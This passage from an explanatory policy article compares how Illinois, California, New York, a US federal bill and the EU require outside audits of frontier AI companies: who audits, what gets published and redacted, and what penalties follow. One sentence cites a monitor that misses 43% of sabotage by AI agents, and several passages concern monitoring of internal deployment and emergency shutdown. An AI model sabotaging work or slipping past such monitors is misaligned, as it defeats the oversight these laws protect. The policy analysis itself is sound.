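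The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the whole report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers will learn who worked on the audit, how they handled conflicts of interest, what methods they used and what kind of information they saw. The lead auditor must sign the results.

The company may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. This is a clear improvement on METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which they had no right to reveal redactions. However, the company makes the redactions, and the copy it must give state officials is redacted too, so the Act doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company and its auditor can compare the redacted and full versions.

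AB 1405 requires auditors to describe gaps in their evidence and anything within the scope that they didn't assess, which some assessors have not had the right to do. But the law requires them to give the report only to the company. The public registry will show who the auditors are and which standards they use, but not what they found. Verifiers designated under SB 813 must report each year to the state on their methods and funding, but not on the results of individual audits.

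SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish their frameworks and reports on new models. These reports include summaries of risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply by saying so.

The EU's Code requires outside evaluation model by model rather than on a fixed schedule. A company needs independent external evaluators when it assesses a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies might use this exception often.

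After release, companies that signed the Code must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. The full results go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### What follows from a failure

An unfavourable audit in Illinois doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The attorney general would have to sue, perhaps using the report as evidence that the company didn't follow its framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives the state no power to stop a company from using the model.

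A company that refuses to hire an auditor faces the same limits on fines. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit would cost at least $1 million, so a company could pay less for skipping its first audit than for commissioning it. Bad publicity might still deter a well-known company. New York has the same maximum fines, but its law doesn't require an audit.

California's new laws penalise auditors rather than AI companies. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, or its designation under SB 813. A company doesn't become liable just for failing to meet a standard under SB 813. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This avoids the worst version of the licensed market that critics fear, in which an easily obtained certificate protects a company from lawsuits by the people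 it harmed.

The governor's experts propose giving the state much more power. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. They would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under current California law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. That change would be important for monitoring, because a monitor that misses 43% of sabotage needs repair even if no agent has attempted any yet.

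The EU has the strongest penalties in force. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, about a hundred times the largest single fine in Illinois. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can require a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers enforce the AI Act. Breaking a promise in the voluntary Code isn't an offence in itself, but it makes it harder for a company to show that it has obeyed the Act.

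| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Who may audit | Against what | How often | What is published | After a failure | Is monitoring of internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: signed, audits from 2028 | A competent outsider the company chooses, with no financial interest in it | The company's own framework and the Act's reporting duties | Every year | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
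| California SB 813: signed, criteria due by May 2027 | Verifiers the state designates | Methods the verifier proposes and the state reviews | No audit required | The state's criteria for verifiers, not audit results | The verifier can lose its designation | It can be, if a company commissions an audit |
| California AB 1405: signed, registration compulsory from 2029 | Registered auditors | State law, using recognised standards where they exist | No audit required | Details of auditors, not their findings | The auditor can lose its registration | It can be, where state law requires the controls |
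| California expert group: proposal | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | Baseline standards set by the state | At all stages from training to deployment | Not settled | Emergency shutdown; loss of the verifier's licence | Yes |
| California SB 53: in force. New York RAISE Act: signed, effective January 2027 | No audit required | The company must follow its own framework | No audit required | Frameworks and reports on new models | Fines of up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Frameworks cover internal risks, but no auditor has to check |
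| FRONTIER Act: federal bill | Licensed verifiers | "Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" | Not settled in the sponsors' summary | Transparency reports and model cards | The verifier can lose its licence | Not settled in the sponsors' summary |
| EU AI Act: in force. Code of Practice: voluntary | Independent, qualified external evaluators | The Act's duties and the company's criteria for acceptable risk | For each model, with two exceptions | Summaries where necessary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Mostly not; evaluators test models bound for the market |
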